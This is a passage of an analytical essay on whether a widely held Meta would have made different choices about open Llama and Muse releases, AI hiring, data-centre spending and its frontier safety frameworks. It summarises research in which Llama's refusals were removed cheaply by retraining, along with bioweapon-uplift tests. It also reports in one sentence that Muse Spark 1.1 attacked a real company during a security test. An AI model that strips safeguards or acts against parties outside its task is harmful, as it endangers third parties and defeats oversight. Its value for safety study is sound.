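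Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's results call in February 2024 that the company would publish general infrastructure, including Llama, and keep its own products proprietary, VentureBeat reported. He saw "mostly advantages to being the open-source leader" because other open models would be available anyway, according to Constellation Research's *Meta's Zuckerberg lays out AI vision with heavy dose of open source*. Shweta Khajuria, who analysed Meta for Wolfe Research, called the strategy "a stroke of genius" later that year, partly because it would attract talented staff.

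Refusing to release Llama openly would also have made it harder for Meta to attract and keep staff. LeCun said he had agreed to develop Meta's language model on condition that it would be free and open, according to Futurism. If directors had kept Llama 2 private, they would have broken that understanding with their chief scientist only months after the Llama team began to leave for Mistral.

### What directors would have heard against

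Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, called Meta's reasons "the big puzzle" and said openness was hard to justify on economic grounds alone. The commercial benefits were also much vaguer in 2023, when Meta made the decision, than in 2024, when Zuckerberg explained it. In spring 2023 the technology newsletter Stratechery judged that Meta sensed an opportunity in open source but did not yet know how to use it.

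A competitor could use Llama against Meta. Llama 2's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, which kept out the largest rivals, but it let smaller ones build whatever they liked. Meta went further with Llama 3.1 by letting developers train other models on its output, so a competitor could gain from Meta's training without doing its own.

Directors would also have heard objections about misuse. OpenAI had stopped publishing its best models and called its earlier openness "just not wise", Confino (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* on the day Llama 2 was released. The objection grew stronger as the models improved. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and large donor to AI safety research, told Goldman in 2024 that he did not oppose open language models, but thought it wrong "to keep releasing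 ever more powerful versions".

Of these objections, a board that cared only about Meta would have given the most weight to the risk of losing revenue and helping competitors. It would have given less weight to misuse, because victims would have had great difficulty recovering anything from the company.

### Release by release

Given these arguments, investors and directors would probably have treated the releases as follows. The entries are judgements, and those for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 in the independent-board version are the least certain.

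| Release | Equal-vote version | Independent-board version |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Approved, for researchers only | Approved, for researchers only |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Approved | Approved, perhaps after a delay of a few months |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | Approved | Approved |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024, largest model | Approved | Delayed for outside tests, with some chance of a veto |
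| Llama 4, April 2025 | Approved | Approved |

In the equal-vote version, the timing of Meta's annual meetings alone would have protected Zuckerberg. Meta released Llama 2 seven weeks after its meeting on 31 May 2023, and Llama 3 before its next meeting on 29 May 2024. Shareholders who disliked the release of Llama 2 would have had no regular chance to replace a director until both models were public, and by then Meta's shares had risen so far that few would have tried. Llama 3.1 followed eight weeks after the 2024 meeting. Investors could have complained to directors between meetings, but no large shareholder is known to have asked Meta to keep Llama private.

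An independent board could have changed the outcome for Llama 2, because Meta's managers were divided. Directors seldom overrule a united management on a technical matter, but they can side with one group of executives against another. The lawyers could have taken their objections to a quarterly board meeting, and directors who had read the senators' letter might well have asked for a few more months of testing or a tighter licence.

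A veto was less likely, with a chance of perhaps one in five. Researchers and criminals already had the first Llama, the new model was weaker than GPT-4, and the commercial arguments for release were reasonable, though nobody could quantify them.

Releasing Llama 3.1 openly would have been a harder decision, for commercial as well as safety reasons. The largest model had cost far more than Llama 2 and was good enough for customers to pay for. Meta could have published the two smaller versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and kept the largest for itself, much as Google published Gemma but not Gemini. This would have preserved most of the goodwill among developers, few of whom could afford to run the largest model themselves. The chance that a board would have chosen this compromise is perhaps one in three.

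Still, the directors would have been reviewing a strategy that seemed to be working, since Llama was popular and its critics could not point to a disaster. The directors would most likely have asked for outside tests, received reassuring results and approved the release a few months late. They might also have removed the clause that allowed developers to train other models on Llama's output, which was the part of the plan most useful to competitors.

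The directors of a widely held Meta would have gained almost nothing by withholding Llama 4, because a disappointing model is worth little as a private product. Futurism reported that the model was a flop, and LeCun blamed Zuckerberg for pressing his unit to hurry. An independent board might have done more good by asking why the model was late and weak.

### Did it take a founder to overrule the lawyers?

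The way Zuckerberg settled the question supports the view that his control was decisive. His executives were deadlocked, some of them feared lawsuits, and he told them to go ahead. Clegg said that one advantage of a founder who still leads his company is "a very short line of command". LeCun said that the gamble required a leader willing to take big swings. A hired chief executive who approved Llama 2 after Galactica and the leak would have known that directors would blame them if a third release went wrong, and would have had little to gain personally if it went well.

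This argument is strongest if Zuckerberg had lost his job before 2023. With equal votes he would still have been chief executive, and a chief executive can overrule the company's lawyers whoever holds the votes. At Microsoft, Nadella released Bing Chat quickly without a founder's votes. Zuckerberg also had allies among Meta's managers, who would have proposed an open Llama under equal voting too. LeCun, Pineau and Bosworth all wanted to publish, and Manohar Paluri, a vice-president, said that AI would advance in the coming decades only "if we go the open route", according to Fortune (2024).

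The opposing argument is that openness was ordinary competitive strategy. Companies often give away one thing to help sell another. IBM put a billion dollars into the free operating system Linux while making its money from computers and services. The AI Now Institute uses this example to show how long big business has backed open software. *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (The Star, July 2024) quotes doubters who said that Meta embraced openness because it had arrived late and wanted to disrupt the field. A hired manager running Meta could have reasoned the same way.

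Meta's later behaviour supports this explanation. When it had a model it hoped to sell, it kept the weights private, though Zuckerberg still had voting control. If he had supported openness mainly out of personal conviction, he could have continued to release the weights.

The IBM comparison is weak in one respect, because a board approving free Linux did not have to consider whether the software might help someone make a weapon. A commercial case strong enough to satisfy investors also makes it easier for directors to stop asking about harm to outsiders. If Llama was good strategy, a widely held Meta would have released it for the same reasons Zuckerberg did, with about the same danger to everyone else.

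### What happened after Meta published

By December 2024 people had downloaded Llama 650 million times and published about 85,000 projects based on it, according to LeCun. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, since one developer may download many versions, and LeCun did not know who all the users were. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI told Goldman that more than 90% of the open models then in use were based on Llama. Goldman Sachs and AT&T were among the companies using it. LeCun said many of the projects trained the model in languages that the large American companies served poorly.

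Harm is much harder to measure, because Meta cannot see what happens on other people's computers. LeCun said at the end of 2024 that he knew of nothing really bad that anyone had done with the models in almost two years. His statement is some evidence against the worst predictions of 2023, but he was defending his own decision, and fraudsters have no reason to tell Meta which model they use.

Experiments show that the built-in refusals offer little protection once the weights are public. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish retrained Llama 2's largest chat model for less than $200 on a single graphics chip, and it then refused only about 1% of harmful requests in one test. In 2024 Volkov removed the refusals from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in half an hour. Any director who approved publication because of Meta's safety training would have been relying on a safeguard that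 a competent programmer could remove in an afternoon.

A model without refusals is dangerous only if its answers help. Gopal and colleagues tested this in 2023 by asking volunteers at a one-day event to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary Llama 2 usually declined to help, while a version with its refusals removed gave some volunteers nearly all the information they needed. But no volunteers used internet search alone, so the experiment could not show how much Llama had added.

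Meta included that comparison when it tested Llama 3.1 before release. Teams of two spent six hours planning an imaginary chemical or biological attack, some with the model and some with only the internet. In a separate test, 62 employees, half of them experts, attempted a hacking exercise with and without the model. Meta found no significant advantage from Llama in either case. Meta was testing its own product, and small trials can miss modest effects. Even so, if an independent board had demanded such evidence in July 2024, the results would have favoured publication. That month, the American government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights.

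Armed forces used Llama. Researchers linked to the Chinese military adapted it, which LeCun played down by saying they could have used one of several excellent Chinese models. That was true when he spoke in December 2024, but less so when the researchers started. Days after news of the adaptation broke, Meta exempted American defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, from its ban on military uses. Chinese companies benefited from Llama too. In January 2025 DeepSeek published two smaller versions of its R1 reasoning model that it had built on Llama.

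The effect of a veto depends on how soon another developer would have published an equally good model. In September 2023, seven weeks after Llama 2, a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which ranked slightly above Llama 2 on a leading table of open models but needed much more computing power. Five months after Llama 3.1, DeepSeek released V3, which outperformed Meta's largest model in DeepSeek's own tests. If DeepSeek had kept to the same timetable, a six-month delay by Meta's directors would have covered the whole period in which Llama 3.1 was the strongest open model.

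These gaps understate Meta's influence if its releases encouraged the others. DeepSeek had studied and used Llama, and developers worldwide had built their tools around it. Meta's choice may therefore have let anyone obtain a strong model sooner, even if each release did little damage in its first few months. Nobody has reliably estimated how much sooner.

The evidence from 2023 and 2024 is a weak guide to newer models. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Chinese open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot were coming close to the American frontier. If Meta's directors refused to release a model, they would therefore keep less out of circulation than in 2024. But newer models can also do far more. Nolan reported that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, and the experiments on Llama suggest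 that people with the weights could remove any refusals built into it. If a board had approved Llama 3.1 because amateurs got no measurable help from six hours with the model, it would have to repeat the test on the newer model, and could get a different result.

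## Would it have made the superintelligence hires and the spending behind them?

When Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025, Zuckerberg found that his AI team had used customised benchmarks, without his knowledge, to make the models look stronger. The business site Quartz, citing *The New York Times*, reports that this upset him. Over the next four months he had Meta buy a stake in a data company, put its co-founder in charge of Meta's AI work and offered researchers at rival laboratories up to $100 million each.

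### The summer of 2025

In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Alexandr Wang, then 28, became Meta's chief AI officer and head of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs, and some of his colleagues came with him. Meta was mostly paying for Wang, his colleagues and what they knew about training models. The stake itself soon looked like a poor investment. Scale earned its money by preparing data for Meta's competitors, and several of them, including Google and OpenAI, began taking their work elsewhere. In July Scale laid off about 14% of its staff.

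Zuckerberg also did much of the recruiting himself. Quartz reports that he contacted more than 45 OpenAI researchers. One senior researcher turned down the post of chief scientist, a title similar to the one LeCun already held. *The New York Times* later reported a package of about $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, who was 24. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told staff that only a few senior people had received offers as large as rivals described. Much of the pay was stock that vested over several years, so its value depended on Meta's share price and on whether recruits stayed. By August Meta had hired more than 50 people, including over 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

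In August Meta divided the new laboratory into four groups and froze hiring, which it described as ordinary planning. In October it cut about 600 jobs there but spared the group that contained most of the expensive recruits. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start a company. He had long argued that text-based models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and Meta had just hired dozens of people who had built such models.

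Meta later cut jobs well beyond the laboratory. In January 2026 it was laying off about a tenth of the 15,000 people in Reality Labs, its virtual-reality and smart-glasses unit, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Meta boosts annual capex sharply on superintelligence push* (2026). By September the company employed 66,775 people, 15% fewer than a year earlier.

Little is known about what the directors did. The lead independent director's letter described their AI oversight only in general terms, and Meta has not said whether they voted on the Scale purchase or whether anybody objected. Most boards would expect to vote on a purchase of that size. The directors' first clearly documented public intervention came in late 2025, months after the recruits had started work. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta deal explained* reports that managers and directors agreed then that the AI plans needed outside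 money.

### What selling shares can achieve

Investors who cannot outvote Zuckerberg can still sell, and a lower share price makes his plans more expensive. Meta recorded $21 billion of stock-based pay in the first nine months of 2026. That is about 26 million shares at $800 each and 35 million at $600, so at the lower price existing shareholders give up more of the company for the same work. They also give up more when Meta sells new shares to raise money. Employees whose earlier awards have lost value may ask for more stock or leave. The fall in the share price on 22 October 2026 also took about $16 billion off Zuckerberg's own stake.

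How much this restrains him depends on how much Meta needs its stock, and in the summer of 2025 Meta needed it very little. It paid for the Scale deal with cash from advertising, and it was buying back its own shares, which would have cost less at a lower price. Only the recruits' pay depended on the stock, and there were few recruits.

In 2022 Meta was in a weaker position. Its shares fell by about a quarter in one day that February, after it first disclosed how much Reality Labs was losing on the "metaverse", Zuckerberg's plan for shared virtual worlds. On 24 October Brad Gerstner, whose fund Altimeter Capital held a small stake, published a letter asking Meta to cut staff costs by at least 20%, reduce yearly capital spending from about $30 billion to $25 billion, and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse. Two days later Meta instead forecast higher spending, and its shares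 lost another quarter of their value.

Zuckerberg then gave way on most of it, although no shareholder could have forced him to. On 9 November Meta announced 11,000 job cuts, and it announced 10,000 more in March 2023. By the end of 2023 it had 23% fewer staff than in September 2022. Capital spending for 2023, which Meta had forecast at $34 billion to $39 billion, came to about $28 billion. But he did not give way on the metaverse, and Reality Labs lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and about $19 billion in 2025. Investors could get him to cut costs, but his control protected the project he cared about most.

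### How investors reacted to each plan

The table shows the change in Meta's share price on the day after its results, or on the day of the announcement, from the 2022 sell-off to the 2026 share sales.

| Date | Move | News about spending | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2022 | −26% | Reality Labs lost $10.2 billion in 2021 | Weak sales forecast; fewer daily Facebook users |
| 27 October 2022 | −25% | $34–39 billion forecast for 2023 | Sales down 4%; profit down by half |
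| 2 February 2023 | +23% | 2023 forecast cut to $30–33 billion | $40 billion buyback; better sales |
| 25 April 2024 | −11% | 2024 forecast raised to $35–40 billion | Weak sales forecast |
| 31 July 2025 | +11% | Costs to grow faster in 2026 | Strong sales forecast |
| 30 October 2025 | −11% | 2026 spending to be "notably larger" | $15.9 billion tax charge |
| 28 January 2026 | +11%, after hours | $115–135 billion forecast for 2026 | Strong sales forecast |
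| April 2026 | −9% | Second quarter without buybacks | First-quarter results |
| 30 July 2026 | −8% | Plan to double computing capacity | Profit below estimates; weak sales forecast |
| 22 October 2026 | −7% | 2026 forecast raised to $135–145 billion; negative cash flow | $9.9 billion legal charge; non-voting shares |
| 26 October 2026 | −2% | Plan to sell about $95 billion of stock | None |

Investors seldom objected to the size of the spending by itself. In January 2026 Meta announced a bigger budget than analysts expected, and its shares rose more than 11% in late trading because it also forecast much higher sales, according to The Business Times' *Meta leans on improved ad business to fuel massive AI spending* (2026). Microsoft's shares fell the same day after it announced a similarly ambitious plan. The July 2025 rise in Meta's shares is the most relevant to the hiring because it came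 after weeks of headlines about $100 million offers, when investors who disliked the offers had already had a chance to sell.

The fall in Meta's share price in October 2025 was the first that the hiring might have helped cause. Meta said pay, particularly for AI staff, would be its second-largest source of cost growth in 2026, according to The Independent's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025). Singh (2025), in *Meta set to raise $25 bn in its biggest-ever bond sale*, attributes the fall to the spending plans. MEXC News' *Meta Plummets After Trump Bill's $16 Billion Tax Charge* (2025), a reprint of a *Forbes* report, gives more weight to the tax charge. The charge was a one-off that would reduce Meta's later tax payments, so the spending was probably the larger worry for investors. Alphabet's shares rose 2.7% that day, which suggests that investors doubted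 Meta in particular.

The evidence for April 2026 is the weakest in the table, since the figure comes from market commentary in Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026). That July, Meta's quarterly free cash flow, the cash left after it pays for equipment, was $784 million, down from $8.55 billion a year before, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta's Stock Just Took an Unexpexted Hit*. The shares fell 8%, according to Semafor's *Meta plunges on AI spending scrutiny* (2026), but they reached a record of almost $800 by mid-August, according to finanzen.at's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026). Part of the October fall was market-wide, as the Nasdaq lost 2.6% that day, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 694 Points as Meta Stock Slumps After Earnings*.

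These reactions may overstate how many investors would have voted against Zuckerberg. Roughly a month after the April fall, about 79% of outside votes supported his re-election. Investors who sell give up their votes, so those who remain are probably friendlier. Shareholders at that meeting asked about dividends, buybacks, Reality Labs and whether Meta would start a cloud business, according to Barchart (2026).

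### Paying for the data centres

Meta's capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025 and will roughly double in 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion and it spent $34.9 billion on equipment, so free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion. Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports that free cash flow had not been negative for more than a decade and puts Meta's future spending commitments at about $825 billion. Meta held $82 billion in cash and securities and had almost as much long-term debt.

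Analysts expect Meta to spend more in 2027, with an average forecast of $174 billion and a high of $280 billion from Raymond James, according to Entrepreneur. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said Meta would not reconsider its pace of spending until 2028 or later. Internal forecasts had shown a need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

Lenders paid for some of the spending. On 30 October 2025, the day after it forecast higher spending and while its shares were falling, Meta set out to sell at least $25 billion of bonds. It had just arranged $27 billion of private finance for a data centre in Louisiana that the investment firm Blue Owl mostly owns, according to Singh. In July 2026 it agreed a $14 billion project in El Paso, Texas, in which funds managed by BlackRock hold 80%, according to The Tribune's *Meta targets up to USD 95 billion in capital offerings*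 (2026). BlackRock is also one of Meta's largest outside shareholders. The clients in those funds may not be the clients who hold Meta shares through BlackRock, but a manager that earns fees on the data centres has a conflict of interest in deciding whether to support building them.

Credit has limits too, and by October 2026 the cost of insuring Meta's debt against default had reached a record, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Set To Record Worst Day In Nearly Three Months*. Meta then turned to shareholders with a plan, which it enlarged on 27 October, to sell $25 billion of ordinary Class A shares at $625 each, $12.5 billion of preferred stock that later converts into shares, and about $60 billion of non-voting Class C shares in 2027. Nvidia, a major supplier of Meta's chips, said it would invest $3 billion.

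### Whether AI needed Zuckerberg's majority

Moelis, the bank that advised the special committee, estimated that Meta could sell about $700 billion of ordinary shares over several years before Zuckerberg held less than half of the votes, according to Clubic (2026), a French technology site. Selling $25 billion of shares, the size of the October sale, at $625 each would add 40 million votes and lower his share of the votes only from 60.6% to about 60.2%.

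The $700 billion estimate depends on the share price, because Zuckerberg is limited to about 1.2 billion new shares. If the price fell from $625 by 64%, the same percentage as in 2022, those shares would raise only about $270 billion. Steadily issuing stock to employees would also use up some of them. Even so, the estimate is more than seven times the October 2026 plan, and Meta could also borrow. It did not need non-voting shares to pay for its AI plans in the next few years.

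Zuckerberg was the obstacle because he told the committee that he would not support a large share sale that cut his voting power. In the equal-vote version, he would have no majority to protect, so directors could have sold ordinary shares as soon as Meta needed money, without an eight-month negotiation or a lawsuit over a new class. In the real world, the planned $60 billion sale of Class C shares has to wait until after the shareholders' trial, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* (2026). His control has therefore delayed part of the money for AI by at least a few months.

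Defenders of founder control can answer that committing the money was harder than finding it. A hired chief executive might not have signed contracts worth hundreds of billions while advertisers still supplied nearly all of Meta's revenue. But hired managers run Amazon and Alphabet, and both companies planned to spend even more in 2026. Meta, though, has no cloud customers to share the cost. Its investors therefore have more reason to be nervous, which gives some support to the idea that a widely held Meta would have spent less.

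### Which decisions would have changed

If all Meta shares had carried equal votes, the company would almost certainly still have made the pay offers. Zuckerberg could make them as chief executive, the 2025 annual meeting was already over, and the new laboratory had produced Muse Spark by the next one. Even if 50 recruits had each received $100 million over four years, the yearly cost would have been $1.25 billion, about 1% of Meta's total costs in 2025.

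Equal votes would have had one practical effect, on the staff stock plan that most outside shareholders opposed in May 2025. If that plan had failed, Meta might have had fewer shares to award. But Nasdaq's rules let a company grant stock to new employees without a shareholder vote if its independent directors approve. So the hiring could have continued, with directors reviewing the largest offers individually.

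An independent board would probably have approved most of the hires and the spending too. Llama 4 had just failed, and directors who worry about falling behind tend to approve the spending needed to catch up. They might have objected to paying one young researcher more than most chief executives earn, partly because existing staff would hear of it. There is perhaps a one in ten chance that they would have refused the whole recruiting campaign.

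It is more doubtful that a widely held Meta would have made the Scale deal. Shareholders do not vote on a cash purchase of a minority stake, so equal votes alone would not have stopped it. If the stake had turned out worthless, Zuckerberg would have borne about $1.9 billion of the loss, which is a reason to think he believed in the deal. Independent directors would have asked why Meta had to buy almost half of a company to hire its founder. The year before, Microsoft had hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in a deal worth about $650 million, and in July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf and hire its leaders.

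A board might have insisted on something like those deals, which would have saved Meta more than $10 billion without changing who led the laboratory. There is perhaps a one-in-three chance that directors would have refused the purchase or sharply reduced it. The chance is no higher because widely held companies sometimes pay such prices too. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, a chip start-up, and hire its leaders.

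With equal votes, the threat to Zuckerberg over data-centre spending would have come late. Before April 2026, investors had welcomed one spending forecast and punished another, and sales were growing fast enough to justify most of the cost. After the July fall, a fund like Altimeter could have nominated rival directors for the May 2027 meeting, and Zuckerberg would have had to take that seriously. The fund's easiest target would have been Reality Labs, which investors have disliked for years and which is expected to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026. Halving that loss would have freed $9 billion or more a year, some of which might have gone to AI.

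An independent board could have acted sooner, since directors approve the budget every year. The directors who negotiated in 2026 accepted the forecasts and wanted the money quickly, so a large cut is unlikely. The board might have slowed construction by 10% to 20%, or $14 billion to $28 billion in 2026, while it waited to see whether customers would pay. It might also have pressed Meta to rent out spare computing power, which Zuckerberg said in May was "definitely on the table". Renting it out would have made the spending safer for shareholders but also supplied other AI developers.

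### Would a smaller spree have been safer?

If Meta had made neither the hires nor the purchase, it would probably not have had a model close to the best in October 2026. Llama 4 was well behind, and Muse Wonder was close. With one fewer strong laboratory, the others would be under less pressure to hurry, and fewer companies would have to agree to any joint slowdown.

The researchers would have worked somewhere anyway, though, and most of them came from laboratories that were ahead of Meta. A smaller hiring spree would have made OpenAI and Google faster if losing these people had slowed them, but there is little sign that it did. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, in the middle of the recruiting, and the 20 or so people it had lost were a tiny part of its staff. Their knowledge of training models probably helped Meta more than their absence hurt OpenAI. The hiring therefore added a competitor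 without visibly slowing the others, which suggests that a smaller spree would have been slightly safer.

Other companies would have bought many of the chips that Meta gave up, because manufacturers could not meet demand. Suppose that an independent board had cut $20 billion from Meta's orders in 2026 and rivals had taken three quarters of the canceled orders. Total spending would have fallen by $5 billion, less than 1% of what Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft planned to spend combined. The effect would be larger over several years, because chipmakers build new factories only if they expect orders to last.

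The commitments may be a greater danger. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power needs revenue from its models soon, so postponing a product for safety costs it more. Li said in October that a larger audience for the Muse agent would need "significant investment" and raise the total cost of running it. Zuckerberg could still postpone Muse that year because advertising covered Meta's expenses and nobody could dismiss him. Directors with the same expenses, answering to investors who had sold the shares after three consecutive earnings reports, would have found it harder to wait. A smaller programme would have made waiting easier whoever was in charge.

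However, a company that is behind loses little by publishing its models' weights, so a weaker Meta would have had more reason to keep doing so. Without the hires, it might have released a successor to Llama 4 in 2026 that was less capable than Muse Wonder but that anyone could retrain.

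## Would it have reversed course on open models and safety rules?

Once Meta had a strong model again, it stopped publishing its best work, later published some of it, and meanwhile rewrote its safety rules. Zuckerberg could make each change without persuading anyone outside the company. Shareholders or directors with power over him would have made Meta's policy steadier only if they had preferred the old policies and noticed him dropping them.

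### From Llama to Muse, and partly back

In July 2024 Zuckerberg called open source the path forward for AI, but he never promised to publish everything. On a podcast that summer he said Meta would stop releasing models openly if their abilities changed in kind and publishing them no longer seemed responsible, according to a TechCrunch report carried by BusinessGhana. In its first safety framework, in February 2025, Meta still wrote that it intended to keep releasing models openly.

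The first exception to this policy was Behemoth, the largest version of Llama 4. Meta finished training it but held it back because it did poorly in internal tests, and testing reportedly stopped when the superintelligence laboratory opened. In July 2025 senior members of the laboratory discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model, a change that needed Zuckerberg's approval. Meta told TechCrunch that its position on open source was "unchanged" and that it would train both kinds of model. Quartz noted that Zuckerberg's memo announcing the laboratory did not mention open source. In a public letter about "personal superintelligence" on 30 July, he wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

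He then led the change himself. By December he was taking part in the daily work on a paid model, code-named Avocado, that Meta might keep closed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025). Meta launched Muse Spark with private weights in April 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that developers could use the newest version through an API.

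In August Meta partly returned to open releases by publishing the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder and kept the weights private. Three days later it published the weights of a version of Muse Spark. This model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). "Most capable" is Meta's own claim. Two linked Apple desktop computers can run the model, so a user doesn't need a cloud provider, which might notice abuse.

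By mid-October, Meta was selling its best model and giving away the previous one. OpenAI, which has no controlling shareholder, had done much the same with gpt-oss in August 2025.

### Revenue or safety

In his July 2025 letter Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason for caution about open models, but most of the reporting points to money. Meta was spending heavily and needed income besides advertising. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg reveals uncertainty behind Meta’s $200 billion AI push* quotes him recalling that when he asked Alexandr Wang whether a cheque for $100 billion or $200 billion would pay off, it was "not clear at all that it was going to work". In 2024 he had argued that giving Llama away cost Meta little because the company did not sell access to models. That stopped being true when Meta began charging for Muse. The better versions of the Muse assistant cost $20 or $100 a month,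 according to Forlini's *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (2026).

The timing of the October release also suggests that revenue mattered more than safety. Meta published Muse Spark three days after it had something better to sell. If Meta had kept Muse Spark private because it was dangerous, the obvious time to publish it would have been when Meta learned that it was less dangerous than feared.

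Defenders of Zuckerberg's account can point out that Meta gave the open version extra safety training. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports that Meta also said the model had passed its release criteria. Such work takes time, so a company waiting for safety reasons might have followed the same schedule. But programmers removed this kind of protection from Llama in an afternoon. Safety may explain part of the wait, but revenue better explains the order of events.

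If money drove the shift to private models, a widely held Meta would have made it too, and perhaps sooner. Forlini cites a September Reuters report that Wall Street had come to expect real revenue from Muse. Investors who had questioned the purpose of Meta's AI spending for three years had little reason to want it to keep giving models away.

A board that cared only about profit would have found Muse Spark Open harder to approve than Llama 2 or Llama 3. Groq, Together AI and other companies now sell access to it, according to Mint, and they compete with Meta's own API. The earlier models had no Meta product to compete with. But Chinese models lead the open-model market, and ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) presents the release as a challenge to them. Directors might have accepted some lost sales to win developers back from those models.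 There is perhaps a two-in-five chance that an independent board would have refused and left Muse Glimmer as Meta's only open Muse model. That is slightly higher than the chance that it would have kept back the largest Llama 3.1.

### What Meta changed in its safety rules

Meta has published two full versions of its safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025) and the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it on 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark came out. Both list catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons, and describe "threat scenarios" that could lead to them. Under both, Meta tests how much a model would help with each scenario and assigns the model to one of three risk levels.

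| Clause | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | Stop development until Meta finds adequate safeguards | Develop with safeguards, if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| High risk | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Release once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Main test | Would the model "uniquely enable" a threat scenario? | Could it "substantially contribute" to one? |
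| Access to a critical model | A small number of experts | Heightened access controls |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control over AI |
| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |
| Publication | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release |
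| Open models | Meta intends to keep releasing them | No such statement |

Dropping the word "stop" sounds worse than it is, because the old rules halted development only until Meta found adequate safeguards. In the new version, Meta promises to continue developing a critical model only after validated safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower, which is nearly as strict. But the new table of risk levels uses a looser phrase, "acceptable levels", so managers have room to choose between the two standards. An employee or director who wants to halt a model has also lost the clearest sentence to cite.

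The new test covers more models. In 2025 a model counted as critical only if a threat scenario would not happen without it, so a similar model from a Chinese developer could almost by definition have kept Meta's out of that category. Now a model is at high risk if it would be a material factor. Meta also used to exclude any outcome that people could already bring about with existing tools, and in 2026 it stopped counting general-purpose AI among those tools. Its experiments still have some of the old problem, because the comparison group may still use existing AI models. Meta will therefore measure less danger in its own models when rivals have published more capable ones.

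Meta now promises to assume that attackers can retrain its open-weight models, and to try such retraining itself before release. This is the most useful change for anyone worried about a repeat of Llama. It matters more than the refusal tests, because people who retrain a downloaded model do not need to trick it into answering. As an illustration of what it might accept on those tests, Meta describes a biological-weapons test in which a model must answer safely at least 80% of the time in ordinary use and 40% of the time under attack.

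The board has only general oversight of compliance and almost no part in any of this. Wang, the chief AI officer, approves releases, and he and the director of alignment and risk, who works under him, also confirm changes to the framework. Whistleblower reports go to the two of them and to an internal governance team. Even board members who read the list of changes at the end of the new version would not have learned that Meta had removed its statement about open releases, because the list omits that change.

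By October Meta was citing a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", the third name for its rules in twenty months. According to *Mark Zuckerberg affirme que Meta a atteint le niveau*, an article on the French site Developpez, Meta launched Muse Wonder under those rules and promised that the full report, with further safety evaluations, would come soon. In April it had promised to publish such reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment".

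An independent board would probably have approved the April version, which covers more dangers and requires more publication than the old one. Directors with good legal advice might have kept the word "stop" and asked to approve later changes.

### The delayed agent

Zuckerberg's best example of restraint is the Muse agent, which he says Meta delayed for several months to work on safety and security. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we ..." he wrote on 15 September, as quoted in Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). He used the delay to argue that laboratories can set their own pace and that the industry does not need a joint slowdown. He wrote that people will not want agents that work against them and that "labs face significant liability if their models cause harm". He also supported outside testing, which he said Meta already did in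 several areas.

Zuckerberg's argument covers harm to customers much better than harm to other people. Both incentives apply to the agent, which Meta runs itself and sells to people who can leave or sue. They hardly apply to Muse Spark Open, which Meta published a month later. A fraudster wants a model that does what he tells it, so competing for users like him doesn't protect anyone else, and his victims would have great trouble holding Meta responsible.

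In early August, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during a test by the security firm Irregular, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also had this kind of accident. It is unclear whether Meta's accident contributed to the delay, which had probably begun before it.

A widely held Meta might have cut the delay by a month or two, but its directors would have struggled to order a launch that their own engineers called unsafe. The direct cost of waiting was small. People downloaded the Muse app about 730,000 times in roughly the first five days after launch, according to the Developpez article. Even if a million people had subscribed at $20 a month, a three-month delay would have cost only $60 million, about 0.03% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Directors would have worried more about OpenAI, which announced a rival product within weeks of the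 launch, and Apple's investors complained when Siri was late.

### Fast in both directions

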